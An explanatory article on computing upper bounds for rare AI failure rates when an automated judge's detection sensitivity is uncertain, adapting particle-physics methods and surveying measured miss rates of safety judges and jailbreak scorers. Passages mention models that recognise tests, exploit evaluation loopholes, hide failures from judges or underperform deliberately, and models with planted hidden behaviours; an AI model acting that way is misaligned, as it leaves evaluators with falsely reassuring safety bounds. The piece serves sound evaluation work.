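# Upper bounds on rare AI failures when detection sensitivity is uncertain: averaging, profiling and Feldman–Cousins intervals

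## The counting problem: failures, hits and detection sensitivity

An upper bound on a rare failure rate is a claim such as "at most one run in 3,500 goes wrong", made after a test that found few or no failures. AI evaluators need such bounds because a test covers far fewer runs than the use that follows it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) puts typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, and the load on deployed language models at billions of queries a day. In the simplest case, the bound takes one line of arithmetic, which medicine has used since the 1980s. The calculation is harder when the test misses some failures and the exact share is unknown. Much of the theory for that case comes from particle physics, where researchers have faced the same problem for decades because detectors miss some of the events they are built to record.

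Suppose an evaluator runs an AI agent 10,000 times on tasks that give it a reason to delete a user's files without permission. An automated judge reads every transcript and flags none. The agent could still have a tendency to delete files without permission. It may do so only once in 20,000 runs and by chance not have done so in these, or it may do so more often and the judge missed the cases.

A trial is one run of the tested system that could contain a failure, and N is the number of trials. The failure rate r is the true share of trials in which the failure occurs, whether or not it is detected. A hit is a trial that the test flags as a failure, and n is the number of hits. Detection sensitivity ε, which physicists call efficiency, is the probability that the test flags a failure when one is present. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language models that monitor other models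 for misbehaviour, uses the complement, 1 − ε, called the miss rate. False alarms are flagged trials that contain no failure, and b is their expected number, which physicists call background. The expected number of true hits is s = N·r·ε, with ε at its nominal value, the evaluator's best single estimate.

The choice of trial deserves more care than it usually gets. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a red-teamer (someone whose job is to provoke failures) who sends a hundred probes, shaping each one by the reply to the last. Because the probes are not independent, together they count as one trial. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 shows how easy it is to confuse units. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, 1,640 responses in all, and reported four prompts with a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. Four in 328 is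 a rate per prompt, but users receive responses, and Kaur points out that nobody can calculate the rate per response from what the card discloses.

A bound for single attempts also doesn't carry over directly to a long series of them. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a dangerous task with four steps and an agent that failed all ten attempts at each step. They ask how many attempts the agent may make before its chance of finishing the whole task could exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The answer is at least 169 if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but ten if the agent keeps the steps it has passed.

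### The Poisson model for hits

A trial contains a failure with probability r, and the test flags that failure with probability ε, so each trial yields a true hit with probability rε. Over N trials this gives N·r·ε true hits on average, and false alarms add b. When hits are rare and trials independent, the count n follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of rare events:

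P(n) = μⁿ·exp(−μ) / n!, with μ = N·r·ε + b.

Cowan and Lista (2025) write the same model for a detector, with selection efficiency in place of ε. Their review, *Statistics*, is a common reference for particle physicists.

A test with a fixed number of trials produces a binomial count, which the Poisson approximates very well when hits are rare and the test is large. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating whole AI systems, gives the exact binomial upper bound after N trials without a hit as 1 − (1 − c)^(1/N) at confidence c. It reports that 29, 299 and 2,995 such trials put the rate below 0.10, 0.01 and 0.001 at 95% confidence. With 29 trials, the Poisson bound is 0.103 and the binomial bound is 0.098. With 10,000 trials, the two differ by less than 0.02%. An evaluator needs the binomial when there are only dozens of trials, or when hits make up more than a few per cent of them. The limits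 to use are then the Clopper–Pearson limits, which standard software computes.

Independence is the shakier assumption. Test writers often generate prompts from a small number of templates, and a system that handles one variant well tends to handle others from the same template well too. Kaur applies the usual correction, which divides N by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average size of a family of prompts and ρ is the correlation within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, 10,000 trials count as about 2,900 independent ones. Kaur treats this as a rough guide and prefers to model the clustering itself, but clustering clearly makes a clean record easier to get and weaker as evidence.

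False alarms matter because real failures are so rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives an example in which 0.1% of items violate a policy and a language model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, so about half of its flags are false. In many red-team tests, a person reads each flagged transcript and removes the false alarms, which brings b close to zero. The calculations here assume b = 0.

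### The limit from zero hits

With no false alarms the chance of seeing no hits is exp(−s). The more true hits the evaluator should have expected, the stranger it is to find none. The 90% upper limit is the value of s at which that chance has dropped to 10%:

exp(−s) = 0.10, so s = ln 10 = 2.30.

For 95% confidence the chance is 5% and s = 3.00. Dividing a limit on s by N·ε gives a limit on r. If the evaluator knows that the judge catches 80% of unauthorised deletions, then N·ε = 8,000, and the failure rate is at most about 2.9×10⁻⁴ at 90% confidence and 3.7×10⁻⁴ at 95%. The 90% limit is roughly one failure in 3,500 runs. At that rate, a system with a billion runs a day would fail nearly 290,000 times daily, so even this clean record of 10,000 trials doesn't rule out a great deal of harm.

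When ε = 1, the 95% upper limit on the event rate after N trials with no events is 3/N, which is known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons for any series of more than 30 patients without a complication. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, trace the reasoning to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who stressed that zero events do not justify concluding that the risk is zero. Kaur applies the bound to AI safety tests, where no harmful output in 520 prompts gives a limit of 0.57%, and none in 2,100 gives 0.14%. Both limits cover only the harm that the scoring rule detects. If it detects four in five harmful outputs, the limits on actual harm are 0.72% and 0.18%.

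The same method works when there are a few hits. With one hit, the evaluator sets the probability of seeing one or fewer hits to 0.10 and solves exp(−s)·(1 + s) = 0.10, which gives s = 3.89. With two hits, s²/2 is added inside the parentheses, and the solution is s = 5.32. In the running example, these values correspond to failure rates of 4.9×10⁻⁴ and 6.7×10⁻⁴.

### Total failures and unseen failures

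The hit count alone bounds only rε, the rate of failures that the test detects. For zero hits in 10,000 trials, that bound is 2.3×10⁻⁴ at 90% confidence, whatever the sensitivity ε. Dividing it by ε gives the limit on the total failure rate r, and multiplying that limit by 1 − ε gives the limit on the unseen rate, r(1 − ε). At ε = 0.8, the limit on the total rate is 2.9×10⁻⁴, of which 5.8×10⁻⁵ is unseen. At ε = 0.2, the limit on the total rises to 1.2×10⁻³, and four-fifths of that is unseen. Which rate an evaluator should report depends on what happens after release. The total rate is appropriate if a deletion does damage whether or not anyone flags it. The unseen rate is appropriate if the system ships with the same judge, and that judge blocks every deletion it flags and is as sensitive in use as in the test.

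Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders, with an automated gate that passes or fails each conversation. In one batch of 100 conversations, the gate failed none, but people who read the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects. The gate tripped only when the agent crashed, gave no answer or broke a hard-coded check, and was not connected to the quality scores. The rule of three would have correctly put the rate of flagged conversations below 3%, but that bound would have been no use for estimating the rate of bad ones. Zhang and colleagues also applied the rule to the gate itself. It caught none of the 23 defects, so its sensitivity to defects of that kind is at most about 13%.

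Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. If a model uses a loophole to keep a failure from being detected, the sensitivity ε is lower than the evaluator thought. If it behaves better because it recognises a test, the failure never occurs in the trial, so correcting for ε cannot account for it, and the bound applies only to r under test conditions.

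### Confidence and coverage

A confidence level describes a procedure, not a single result. Imagine that the evaluator repeats the whole test of 10,000 trials many times on the same system and computes a new limit each time. The share of those limits that lie at or above the true rate is the coverage of the procedure. A valid 90% procedure has coverage of at least 90% whatever the true rate may be. Feldman and Cousins (1997), in *A Unified Approach to the Classical Statistical Analysis of Small Signals*, warn against reading a confidence interval as a 90% probability that the true value lies inside it. That would be a Bayesian statement, and it needs a prior, a distribution of belief about r before the test. (For the simple Poisson limit the numbers coincide: Cowan and Lista note that a uniform prior gives the same upper limit.)

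Coverage comes from the statistician Jerzy Neyman's construction, which in effect tests every candidate rate. The table shows this test for a few rates, given zero hits in 10,000 trials and a sensitivity of 0.8.

| Candidate failure rate | Expected true hits | Chance of zero hits | In the 90% interval? | In the 95% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1×10⁻⁴ | 0.8 | 45% | yes | yes |
| 2×10⁻⁴ | 1.6 | 20% | yes | yes |
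| 3×10⁻⁴ | 2.4 | 9.1% | no | yes |
| 4×10⁻⁴ | 3.2 | 4.1% | no | no |

Each candidate failure rate has an acceptance region, a set of counts whose total probability at that rate is at least 90%. The interval consists of the candidates whose acceptance region contains the observed count, and the largest of these is the upper limit. An ordering rule determines which counts enter the region first. For an upper limit, the rule adds high counts first and leaves out the lowest, because only a shortage of hits is evidence against a high failure rate.

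Because hits come in whole numbers, actual coverage is seldom exactly 90%. If the true rate is 4×10⁻⁴, the 90% limit fails only when the evaluator sees no hits, which happens 4.1% of the time, so coverage is 95.9%. If the true rate is below 2.9×10⁻⁴, the limit cannot fail, because even zero hits produce a limit above it. Feldman and Cousins regard this excess coverage as a drawback because it reduces the power to reject false values. Cousins and Wasserman (2024), in *PHYSTAT Informal Review*, report that physicists usually tolerate some excess coverage but consider a material shortfall disqualifying.

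A one-sided 90% upper limit allows up to a 10% chance that the limit is too low. A central 90% interval also has a lower end, and it allows up to a 5% chance of error on each side. For one hit, the one-sided 90% limit on s is 3.89, while the central 90% interval runs from 0.051 to 4.74. Two evaluators can therefore use the same data and the same 90% level but report upper limits that differ by about a fifth. They must choose one form before seeing the count, because a choice that depends on the result can push coverage below the stated level.

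### When the sensitivity is uncertain

So far we have assumed that the evaluator knows ε exactly. In practice, the evaluator estimates ε by running the test on known failures. This gives a nominal value and a relative uncertainty σ, which is the standard deviation of the sensitivity divided by the nominal value.

The sensitivity is then a nuisance parameter, an unknown quantity that affects the data but is not what the evaluator wants to bound. The expected number of false alarms can be another.

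Averaging, or marginalising, removes ε by integrating over a probability distribution π(ε) that describes what the evaluator knows about ε. The result, ∫P(n | r, ε)·π(ε) dε, depends only on the count n and the failure rate r.

Profiling removes ε by setting it, for each candidate failure rate, to the value that best fits the data. The data include the measurements of the sensitivity, so values of ε far from those measurements worsen the fit.

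Suppose two evaluators each compute an upper limit on the failure rate from zero hits in 10,000 trials, with the same nominal sensitivity of 0.8. One knows the sensitivity to within 2%, the other to within 30%. It would be absurd for the second to report the smaller limit, since she could then strengthen a safety claim by throwing away calibration data. Her judge may be better or worse than she thinks, and an upper limit has to guard against the worse case. We can therefore call a limit intuitive if knowing the sensitivity less well does not lower it when the hits and nominal sensitivity stay the same.

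According to Cowan and Lista, extra nuisance parameters ordinarily increase the uncertainty about the quantity of interest. Correct coverage does not guarantee this, because coverage measures only how often a procedure succeeds over repeated tests. A procedure with correct coverage can still give a tighter limit from the same count when less is known about a nuisance parameter. Cousins recalls that he and Virgil Highland wrote their 1992 paper on upper limits to counter such an effect, in which intervals from a discrete count became shorter when a continuous nuisance parameter was added to the model. Hill showed in *Comment on "Including Systematic Uncertainties in Confidence Interval Construction for Poisson Statistics"* that some intervals physicists published later still have this problem.

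## Measuring detection sensitivity with known failures

An evaluator can measure a test's sensitivity, ε, by running the test on known failures, called controls. If the test flags m of M controls, the natural estimate of ε is m/M, and its reliability depends largely on M.

Particle physicists call one version of this method tag-and-probe. *Practical Statistics for Particle Physics* (2019) gives the example of a physicist measuring how often a detector recognises positrons. A particle called the J/ψ can decay into an electron and a positron, so she collects 1,000 pairs of tracks whose combined mass matches that of the J/ψ and whose negative track the detector has identified as an electron. The other track should then be a positron. In 900 of the pairs, the detector identifies it as a positron, which gives an efficiency of 90.0 ± 0.9%. The method works because she chooses the pairs without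 using the positron identification.

### Finding controls

Likewise, the controls for an AI test must not be chosen by the judge being tested. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports 6,642 human labels on responses from models under attack, but only for responses that an automated judge had already flagged. People found 1,437 of these harmful, so the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, was 22%. These labels can't be used to estimate the judge's sensitivity, because people never saw the harmful responses it missed.

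The study made this choice because most unflagged responses are harmless and labelling them is expensive. Finding controls takes more reading as failures get rarer, and at a failure rate of one in 10,000, a person has to read about 10,000 transcripts to find a single control. Evaluators therefore look for controls where failures are common, for example in transcripts of weaker models or of models under attack. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) states the assumption that makes this legitimate, which is that the judge flags a real failure with the same probability in the control set as in the test. The share of failures may differ, so half of a control set can be failures even if the test contains almost none.

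An evaluator can also plant failures. The simplest way is to write an unauthorised deletion into an otherwise ordinary transcript. A more ambitious way is to train a model to fail and run the whole test on it. *AuditBench* (Conmy, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) released 56 language models for this purpose, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a geopolitical loyalty, that it does not disclose when asked. If the test concerns an ability, such as writing working exploits, a model that has already shown the ability elsewhere can serve as the control.

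Planted failures also need checking. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models against criteria fixed in advance. Seven passed by showing their planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the unmodified model, Qwen3-14B. An evaluator who used the other six as controls might record misses when there was little to detect. Her estimate of ε would then be too low and her limit on r too high, which is the safer direction for an error. If controls are easier to detect than real failures, her estimate of ε will be too high and her limit on r too low.

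### From a count of controls to an uncertainty

The Clopper–Pearson interval for ε comes from testing every candidate sensitivity, much as the limit on r comes from testing every candidate failure rate. If the test detects 18 of 20 controls, the 95% interval runs from 0.68 to 0.99. A test with a sensitivity of 0.68 would detect 18 or more controls only 2.5% of the time, and one with a sensitivity of 0.99 would detect 18 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. If the test detects all 20, only the lower bound matters. Solving ε²⁰ = 0.05 gives a bound of 0.86 at 95% confidence, so the test could still miss about one failure in seven.

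Averaging over the sensitivity requires a distribution for ε as well as an interval. If the evaluator starts from a uniform prior, Bayes' rule gives

π(ε) ∝ εᵐ·(1 − ε)^(M − m).

This is a Beta distribution with parameters m + 1 and M − m + 1. *Treatment of Errors in Efficiency Calculations* derives it for detector efficiencies, and *Calorimeter-Based Triggers at the ATLAS Detector for Searches for Supersymmetry* (2012) applies it to triggers, the systems that select which collisions a detector records. Its mean is (m + 1)/(M + 2). With that mean as the nominal sensitivity, the relative uncertainty is

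σ = √[(M − m + 1) / ((m + 1)(M + 3))].

| Controls detected | 95% Clopper–Pearson interval | Posterior mean | Standard deviation | σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 0.28 to 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.16 | 22% |
| 18 of 20 | 0.68 to 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.072 | 8.3% |
| 20 of 20 | 0.83 to 1 | 0.95 | 0.043 | 4.5% |

The textbook standard error, √[ε(1 − ε)/M], works well for 900 positrons in 1,000 but gives zero for 20 controls in 20. *Estimating the selection efficiency* (2009) warns that symmetric errors behave very poorly in small samples and at extreme efficiencies. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found the same in simulated AI evaluations with as few as three questions. At small sizes, only Bayesian intervals and Wilson intervals (an improved version of the textbook formula) came close to their stated coverage. Even with the right σ, an evaluator should not use a normal distribution, because for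 20 of 20 it would put about 15% of its probability on sensitivities above 1.

The choice of prior has some effect on σ. *Estimating the selection efficiency* recommends the Jeffreys prior, which adds a half instead of one to each count, for experimenters who know nothing about the efficiency beforehand. It lowers σ only from 8.3% to 7.8% for 18 of 20, but from 4.5% to 3.3% for 20 of 20. The change is larger for 20 of 20 because the estimated miss rate depends more on the prior when the data contain no misses.

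For planning, σ is roughly √[(1 − ε)/(εM)]. At a sensitivity of 0.8, an evaluator needs about 625 controls for a σ of 2%, while three are enough for 30%. At a sensitivity of 0.2, she needs sixteen times as many controls for the same σ.

### Measured error rates of automated judges

*How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used two AI judges to find responses that advance the Chinese government's official narrative, for instance by describing a detention camp as a training centre. Three experts labelled a sample of 200 responses and found, by majority vote, that 41 advanced the narrative. One judge, Claude Opus 4.7, caught 18 of the 41 and wrongly flagged three of the other 159. The other, GPT-5.5, caught 19 and wrongly flagged one. Each judge missed more than half of the 41, although most of its flags were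 correct.

The Opus judge still agreed with the experts on 87% of the sample, because most responses were clean and it passed them. Agreement is therefore a poor substitute for sensitivity. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini et al., 2026) reports 100% agreement on 200 answers for a judge that grades reasoning questions, but this shows little about the judge's sensitivity unless many of those answers contained the errors it was meant to detect.

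Judges of harmful content vary just as much. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) ran eight automated evaluators on the same 1,040 responses from two Llama models under attack. A human annotator had labelled 48 of the responses as successful attacks. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, missed three of the 48, and OpenAI's moderation tool missed 35. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) checked a judge built from three automated scorers against 600 labelled jailbreaks, or attempts to get past a model's safeguards. The judge missed 58 of the 246 successful attempts. The judge in *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that process audio, missed only three of 186 unsafe responses but wrongly flagged 43 of 314 safe ones.

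*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports a false-negative rate of 9.6% for its judge and concludes that the judge misses one violation in ten, but this rate divides the 26 misses by all 270 labelled responses. The reported precision implies about 195 true violations, so the judge missed 13% of them. *SARSteer* likewise divides its three misses by 500 instead of 186. Neither error changes much here, because failures made up a large part of both samples. In a sample of 1,000 with ten failures, the same calculation would give a false-negative rate of 1% for a judge that missed all ten.

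| Judge | Failures caught | Sensitivity | σ | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SARSteer* judge | 183 of 186 | 98% | 1% | 43 of 314 (14%) |
| Llama Guard 3 (Wan and colleagues) | 45 of 48 | 94% | 4% | 20 of 992 (2.0%) |
| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* judge | about 169 of 195 | 87% | 3% | about 10 of 75 (13%) |
| Search for refusal phrases (Wan and colleagues) | 41 of 48 | 85% | 6% | 27 of 992 (2.7%) |
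| Three combined scorers (Timm and colleagues) | 188 of 246 | 76% | 4% | 8 of 354 (2.3%) |
| HarmBench classifier (Wan and colleagues) | 27 of 48 | 56% | 12% | 6 of 992 (0.6%) |
| GPT-5.5 (Yang and colleagues) | 19 of 41 | 46% | 16% | 1 of 159 (0.6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Yang and colleagues) | 18 of 41 | 44% | 17% | 3 of 159 (1.9%) |
| OpenAI Moderation (Wan and colleagues) | 13 of 48 | 27% | 22% | 45 of 992 (4.5%) |

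The σ column comes from the Beta posterior and covers only sampling error. The labels are also uncertain. In Yang and colleagues' study, pairs of experts agreed on only 65% of responses on average. Timm and colleagues had reviewers do a second, blind review of the 84 cases in which the judge and labeller disagreed. The reviewers decided that 16 of the 74 apparent misses were not successful attacks, and the miss rate fell from 28.5% to 23.6%. Nobody rechecked the cases in which the judge and labeller agreed, so the review could find only mistakes that had counted against the judge.

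The sampling affects the estimate even more. For 400 of their 600 examples, Timm and colleagues sampled about equally from attempts the judge had flagged and attempts it had not, and all 246 successes are among these 400. The sensitivity of 76% would be right for the original pool of attempts only if the judge had flagged about half of that pool. If it had flagged one attempt in five, each unflagged example should count for more, and the same labels would imply a sensitivity of about 46%. An evaluator who samples by the judge's verdict has to reweight the examples to match the original pool before reporting a sensitivity.

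The other 200 examples came from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and after the review none of them was a successful attack. Sensitivity therefore could not be measured on the two models that resisted best. A bound on rare failures is most useful for systems like these, but the evaluator has to take her controls from systems that fail more often.

### Sensitivity as a product of stages

A labelled transcript already contains the failure, so it can test the judge but cannot show how often the test brings a failure out. This doesn't matter if r is the failure rate under test conditions. If the evaluator wants to bound the rate in real use, ε needs another factor, the probability that a failure which would occur in use also occurs in the test:

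ε = P(the test elicits the failure) × P(the judge flags it, given that it was elicited).

Models with planted behaviours can help measure the first factor if the tested system does not deliberately underperform. The result depends on how the behaviours were planted. Conmy and colleagues found that models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations, and that better training against confession made audits harder still.

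The product is exact if the evaluator measures the second factor on failures that the test itself elicited. If she uses failures from elsewhere, she has to assume that the two stages err independently. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, also multiply the rates for a chain of two judges, in which the second evaluates only what the first has flagged. With sensitivities of 0.90 and 0.85, the chain catches 77% of successful attacks, but it lowers the false-alarm rate from 30% to 3%. They add that two judges built on the same model tend to fail on the same inputs, in which case multiplying their rates is no longer valid.

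Runs that cannot be scored reduce sensitivity separately from the judge's errors. Noumi and colleagues point out that red-teaming software often records a run that crashed, or that the model's provider blocked, as a failed attack. If this happens to a share u of the real successes, sensitivity is multiplied by 1 − u. For example, if u is 20%, a judge that catches 90% of the successes it scores catches 72% of all successes. The researchers expect successful attacks to go unscored more often than unsuccessful ones, since a provider is more likely to block a harmful response.

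For independent stages, the relative uncertainties combine as

1 + σ² = (1 + σ₁²)(1 + σ₂²), so σ ≈ √(σ₁² + σ₂²) when both are small.

Suppose the test elicits the failure in four of five planted models, and the judge flags 18 of 20 labelled failures. The combined sensitivity is 0.71 × 0.86 = 0.62, and σ is 24%, only slightly more than the 22% from elicitation alone. If both success rates stayed the same, labelling another 180 transcripts would reduce σ only to about 22%, while testing 15 more planted models would reduce it to 14%.

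### Shared and per-failure variation

Some failures are easier to catch than others. A judge may flag every deletion of a whole directory but only 60% of the deletions hidden inside a longer script. If the two kinds are equally common and failures are independent, a random failure has an 80% chance of detection. In general, if detectability varies from failure to failure with density f(e), the chance that a trial produces a hit is

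r·∫ e·f(e) de = r·ε̄,

where ε̄ is the mean. The trials remain independent and each has the same chance of a hit, so the count follows the same distribution as if every failure had detectability ε̄. The spread of f has no effect on the limit.

Uncertainty about the mean sensitivity does not average out over trials. Suppose the judge catches either all deletions or 60% of them, and the evaluator does not know which. After 10,000 trials without a hit, the 90% limit on r is 2.3×10⁻⁴ in the first case and 3.8×10⁻⁴ in the second. A million trials without a hit would make both limits a hundred times smaller, but the second would still be 1.67 times the first. Every trial shares the same unknown sensitivity, so only more or better controls can reduce the uncertainty about it.

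When there are hits, uncertainty in the detection sensitivity adds to the spread of the estimated failure rate. The relative standard deviation of the estimate is about √(1/μ + σ²), where μ is the expected number of hits and σ is the relative standard uncertainty in the sensitivity. With σ at 8.3%, the relative standard deviation is 51% for four expected hits, almost all of it from the small count. For 400 expected hits it is about 10%, and no number of trials brings it below 8.3%.

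Real failures fall between these cases, because failures of the same type tend to be similarly easy or hard to detect. In Wan and colleagues' data, the HarmBench classifier missed 5 of the 22 successful attacks on Llama-2 but 16 of the 26 on Llama-3, and 14 of those 16 were responses to requests for misinformation such as fake news. The miss rate of Timm and colleagues' judge ranged from 11% for cyberattacks to 33% for biology, though with only 42 to 60 successes per domain, chance may explain part of that spread. The ε in the bound should be an average over types, weighted by each type's share of the failures being bounded. If the biology figure is right, an evaluator who used the pooled sensitivity of 76% in a test on biology alone would report a limit about 13% too low.

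Clustering of failures can greatly increase the chance of a clean record. Suppose a test contains five failures on average and the judge catches 80% of them. If the failures are independent, the chance of a clean record is exp(−4), or 1.8%. If they come in groups of five from the same prompt template, and the judge catches or misses each group as a whole, the test contains one group on average and the chance of a clean record is exp(−0.8), or 45%.

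Controls cluster in the same way. If 20 controls come from four templates, five from each, with a correlation of 0.5 within a template, Kaur's correction for trials makes them equivalent to about 6.7 independent controls. Detecting 18 of the 20 then gives a σ of about 16% instead of 8.3%.

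## Averaging over the sensitivity: the Cousins–Highland upper limit

The evaluator gets a nominal sensitivity and a σ from controls, but she still has to account for σ in the upper limit on r. Robert Cousins and Virgil Highland published a simple way to do this in 1992, in *Incorporating systematic uncertainties into an upper limit*. They wanted to bound the rate of a particle reaction from a count of events. The factor linking the rate to the expected count was the integrated luminosity, which was measured separately and had its own error. In an AI test, the corresponding factor is N·ε.

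The method treats the failure rate r as fixed but unknown, and gives ε a probability distribution π(ε). The evaluator picks a candidate r and works out, for every possible ε, the chance of seeing n or fewer hits. She averages these chances, weighting each by π(ε), and raises r until the average falls to 10%:

∫ P(n or fewer hits | r, ε)·π(ε) dε = 0.10.

The r that solves this equation is the 90% upper limit. If she knows ε exactly, averaging changes nothing and she gets the ordinary limit.

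In the earlier example, the judge catches either all unauthorised deletions or 60% of them. If the evaluator thinks the two equally likely, the mean sensitivity is 0.8. If she knew the sensitivity was exactly 0.8, her 90% upper limit after 10,000 trials without a hit would be 2.88×10⁻⁴. At that failure rate, the chance of no hits is 5.6% if the judge catches everything and 17.8% if it catches 60%. The average is 11.7%, which is above 10%, so she cannot exclude this rate at 90% confidence. The average falls to 10% at a rate of 3.11×10⁻⁴, which is the Cousins–Highland limit, 8% above the limit for a known sensitivity of 0.8.

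For a continuous distribution, she can do the same by simulation. She draws many values of ε from π(ε), computes the chance of n or fewer hits for each, and takes the mean. She has to average the probabilities rather than the limits. Averaging the two limits in the example would give 3.07×10⁻⁴, which is slightly too low.

### A hybrid of Bayesian and frequentist reasoning

The chance of n or fewer hits at a fixed r is a frequentist quantity, but the distribution π(ε) is Bayesian. The judge's actual sensitivity would be the same in every repetition of the test, so the averaged 10% is not the frequency of anything in those repetitions.

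According to Cousins and Wasserman, Cousins and Highland did not realise that they were combining a Bayesian distribution with a frequentist limit until the physicist Fred James made them see it, before publication. The statistician George Box had already derived the same mathematics using a Bayesian approach. His prior predictive p-value is calculated by first averaging over the unknown parameter to predict the data, then finding the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed. Box's calculation and the Cousins–Highland one differ only in the order of a sum and an integral.

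Cousins, Linnemann and Tucker, in *Evaluation of three methods for calculating statistical significance*, concede that mixing Bayesian and frequentist methods lacks a solid foundation, because it brings either a distribution for an unknown true value into a frequentist calculation or the probability of unobserved data into a Bayesian one. They argue that anyone who quotes a confidence level is making a frequentist claim, no matter how they computed it, so the method should be judged by its coverage. They report that Cousins–Highland limits appear to be conservative.

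Averaging is nonetheless relatively rare at the Large Hadron Collider today. Cousins attributes this to the field's frequentist tradition, to software that makes profiling the default, and to a false impression that frequentists cannot justify any method inspired by Bayes.

### The Gaussian case

The equation is easiest to solve for zero hits. Let x be the ratio of the actual sensitivity to the nominal one, so that x has mean 1 and standard deviation σ. The expected number of true hits is then s·x, and the chance of a clean record is exp(−s·x). If x follows a Gaussian distribution, completing the square gives the average of this exponential as exp(−s + σ²s²/2). Setting it to 0.10 leads to

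s − σ²s²/2 = ln 10, so s = [1 − √(1 − 2σ²·ln 10)] / σ².

With a σ of 10%, s is 2.33 instead of 2.30.

When there are hits, a short expansion gives a good approximation. Let F(μ) be the chance of n or fewer hits when the expected number is μ, and let U₀ be the limit on s for a known sensitivity. Uncertainty in the sensitivity spreads μ around s with a variance of s²σ², which raises the average of F by about F″(U₀)·U₀²σ²/2. To bring the average back to 0.10, the evaluator has to increase s from U₀ to some larger U, which changes F by about F′(U₀)·(U − U₀). For a Poisson count, F″(μ) = −F′(μ)·(1 − n/μ), and the two changes cancel when

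U ≈ U₀·[1 + (U₀ − n)·σ²/2].

The table gives the 90% limits on s from the full average, with the Gaussian cut off at zero because a sensitivity cannot be negative.

| Hits | σ = 0 | σ = 10% | σ = 20% | σ = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.30 | 2.33 | 2.42 | 2.60 |
| 1 | 3.89 | 3.95 | 4.14 | 4.52 |
| 2 | 5.32 | 5.41 | 5.71 | 6.31 |

The approximation is within 1% of these values for σ up to 20% and about 2–3% too low at 30%. The correction grows with the square of σ, so moderate uncertainty raises the limit only slightly. For the two evaluators described earlier, who have the same clean record, the limit is 2.88×10⁻⁴ with a σ of 2% and 3.25×10⁻⁴ with a σ of 30%. The less well-informed evaluator should report a larger limit, and hers is 13% larger.

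That small penalty is also the main reason for caution, because the average lets the possibility of a good judge offset the possibility of a bad one. Suppose the sensitivity of the second evaluator's judge is 0.56, one standard deviation below her estimate. If the true failure rate were 3.25×10⁻⁴, she would see a clean record 16% of the time, not 10%. Her limit keeps this probability at 10% only on average over the sensitivities she considers possible.

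### Why the zero-hit limit can only rise

The curve exp(−s·x) is convex, so it falls steeply at first and then flattens out. A sensitivity below the nominal value therefore raises the chance of a clean record by more than a sensitivity equally far above it lowers that chance. In the example with two possible sensitivities, the bad judge raised the 10% chance of a clean record by 7.8 percentage points, while the good judge lowered it by only 4.4.

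Jensen's inequality states this in general: the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. For the chance of a clean record,

average of exp(−s·x) ≥ exp(−s·average of x) = exp(−s).

At s = 2.30 the right-hand side is 0.10, so the left-hand side is at least 0.10, and the evaluator has to raise s to bring it down. Spreading the distribution further around the same mean raises the average again at every s. So the limit for zero hits never falls as the sensitivity becomes less certain, whatever the shape of π(ε), provided the nominal sensitivity is the mean of the distribution and stays the same.

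For one or more hits, F is convex only where the expected count exceeds n, so Jensen's inequality does not apply directly. But at 90% confidence, for any n up to 20, the tangent to F at U₀ lies on or below F over the whole range. The average of this line is its value at the mean, which is 0.10. The average of F is therefore at least 0.10, and uncertainty again cannot lower the limit below U₀.

Both arguments concern a one-sided limit, in which the evaluator averages the probability of n or fewer hits. *Coverage Of Confidence Intervals For Poisson Statistics In Presence Of Systematic Uncertainties* generalises the method by averaging first and then applying any ordering rule the experimenter chooses. Hill analysed the falling limits in a version with likelihood-ratio ordering.

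### When the shape of the distribution matters

The Gaussian formula gives no upper limit when σ exceeds 0.47. The expression s − σ²s²/2 has a maximum of 1/(2σ²), which is then below ln 10, so no failure rate, however high, would bring the averaged chance of a clean record down to 10%. This happens because the Gaussian includes negative sensitivities, for which exp(−s·x) grows with s and eventually dominates the average. At 95% confidence, the formula gives no limit above a σ of about 0.41.

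An evaluator can get there without an especially bad test. If her judge detects one control out of three, a uniform prior gives a Beta posterior with a mean of 0.4 and a σ of 50%. Stenson met a similar problem in *A more exact solution for incorporating multiplicative systematic uncertainties*, which extends the averaging idea to rates that come from a fit instead of a count. In his example, with a fitted rate three standard errors below zero, an existing shortcut that ignored the limits on the Gaussian became unreliable once σ reached 30%. Restricting the efficiency to values between 0 and 1 gave an acceptable limit.

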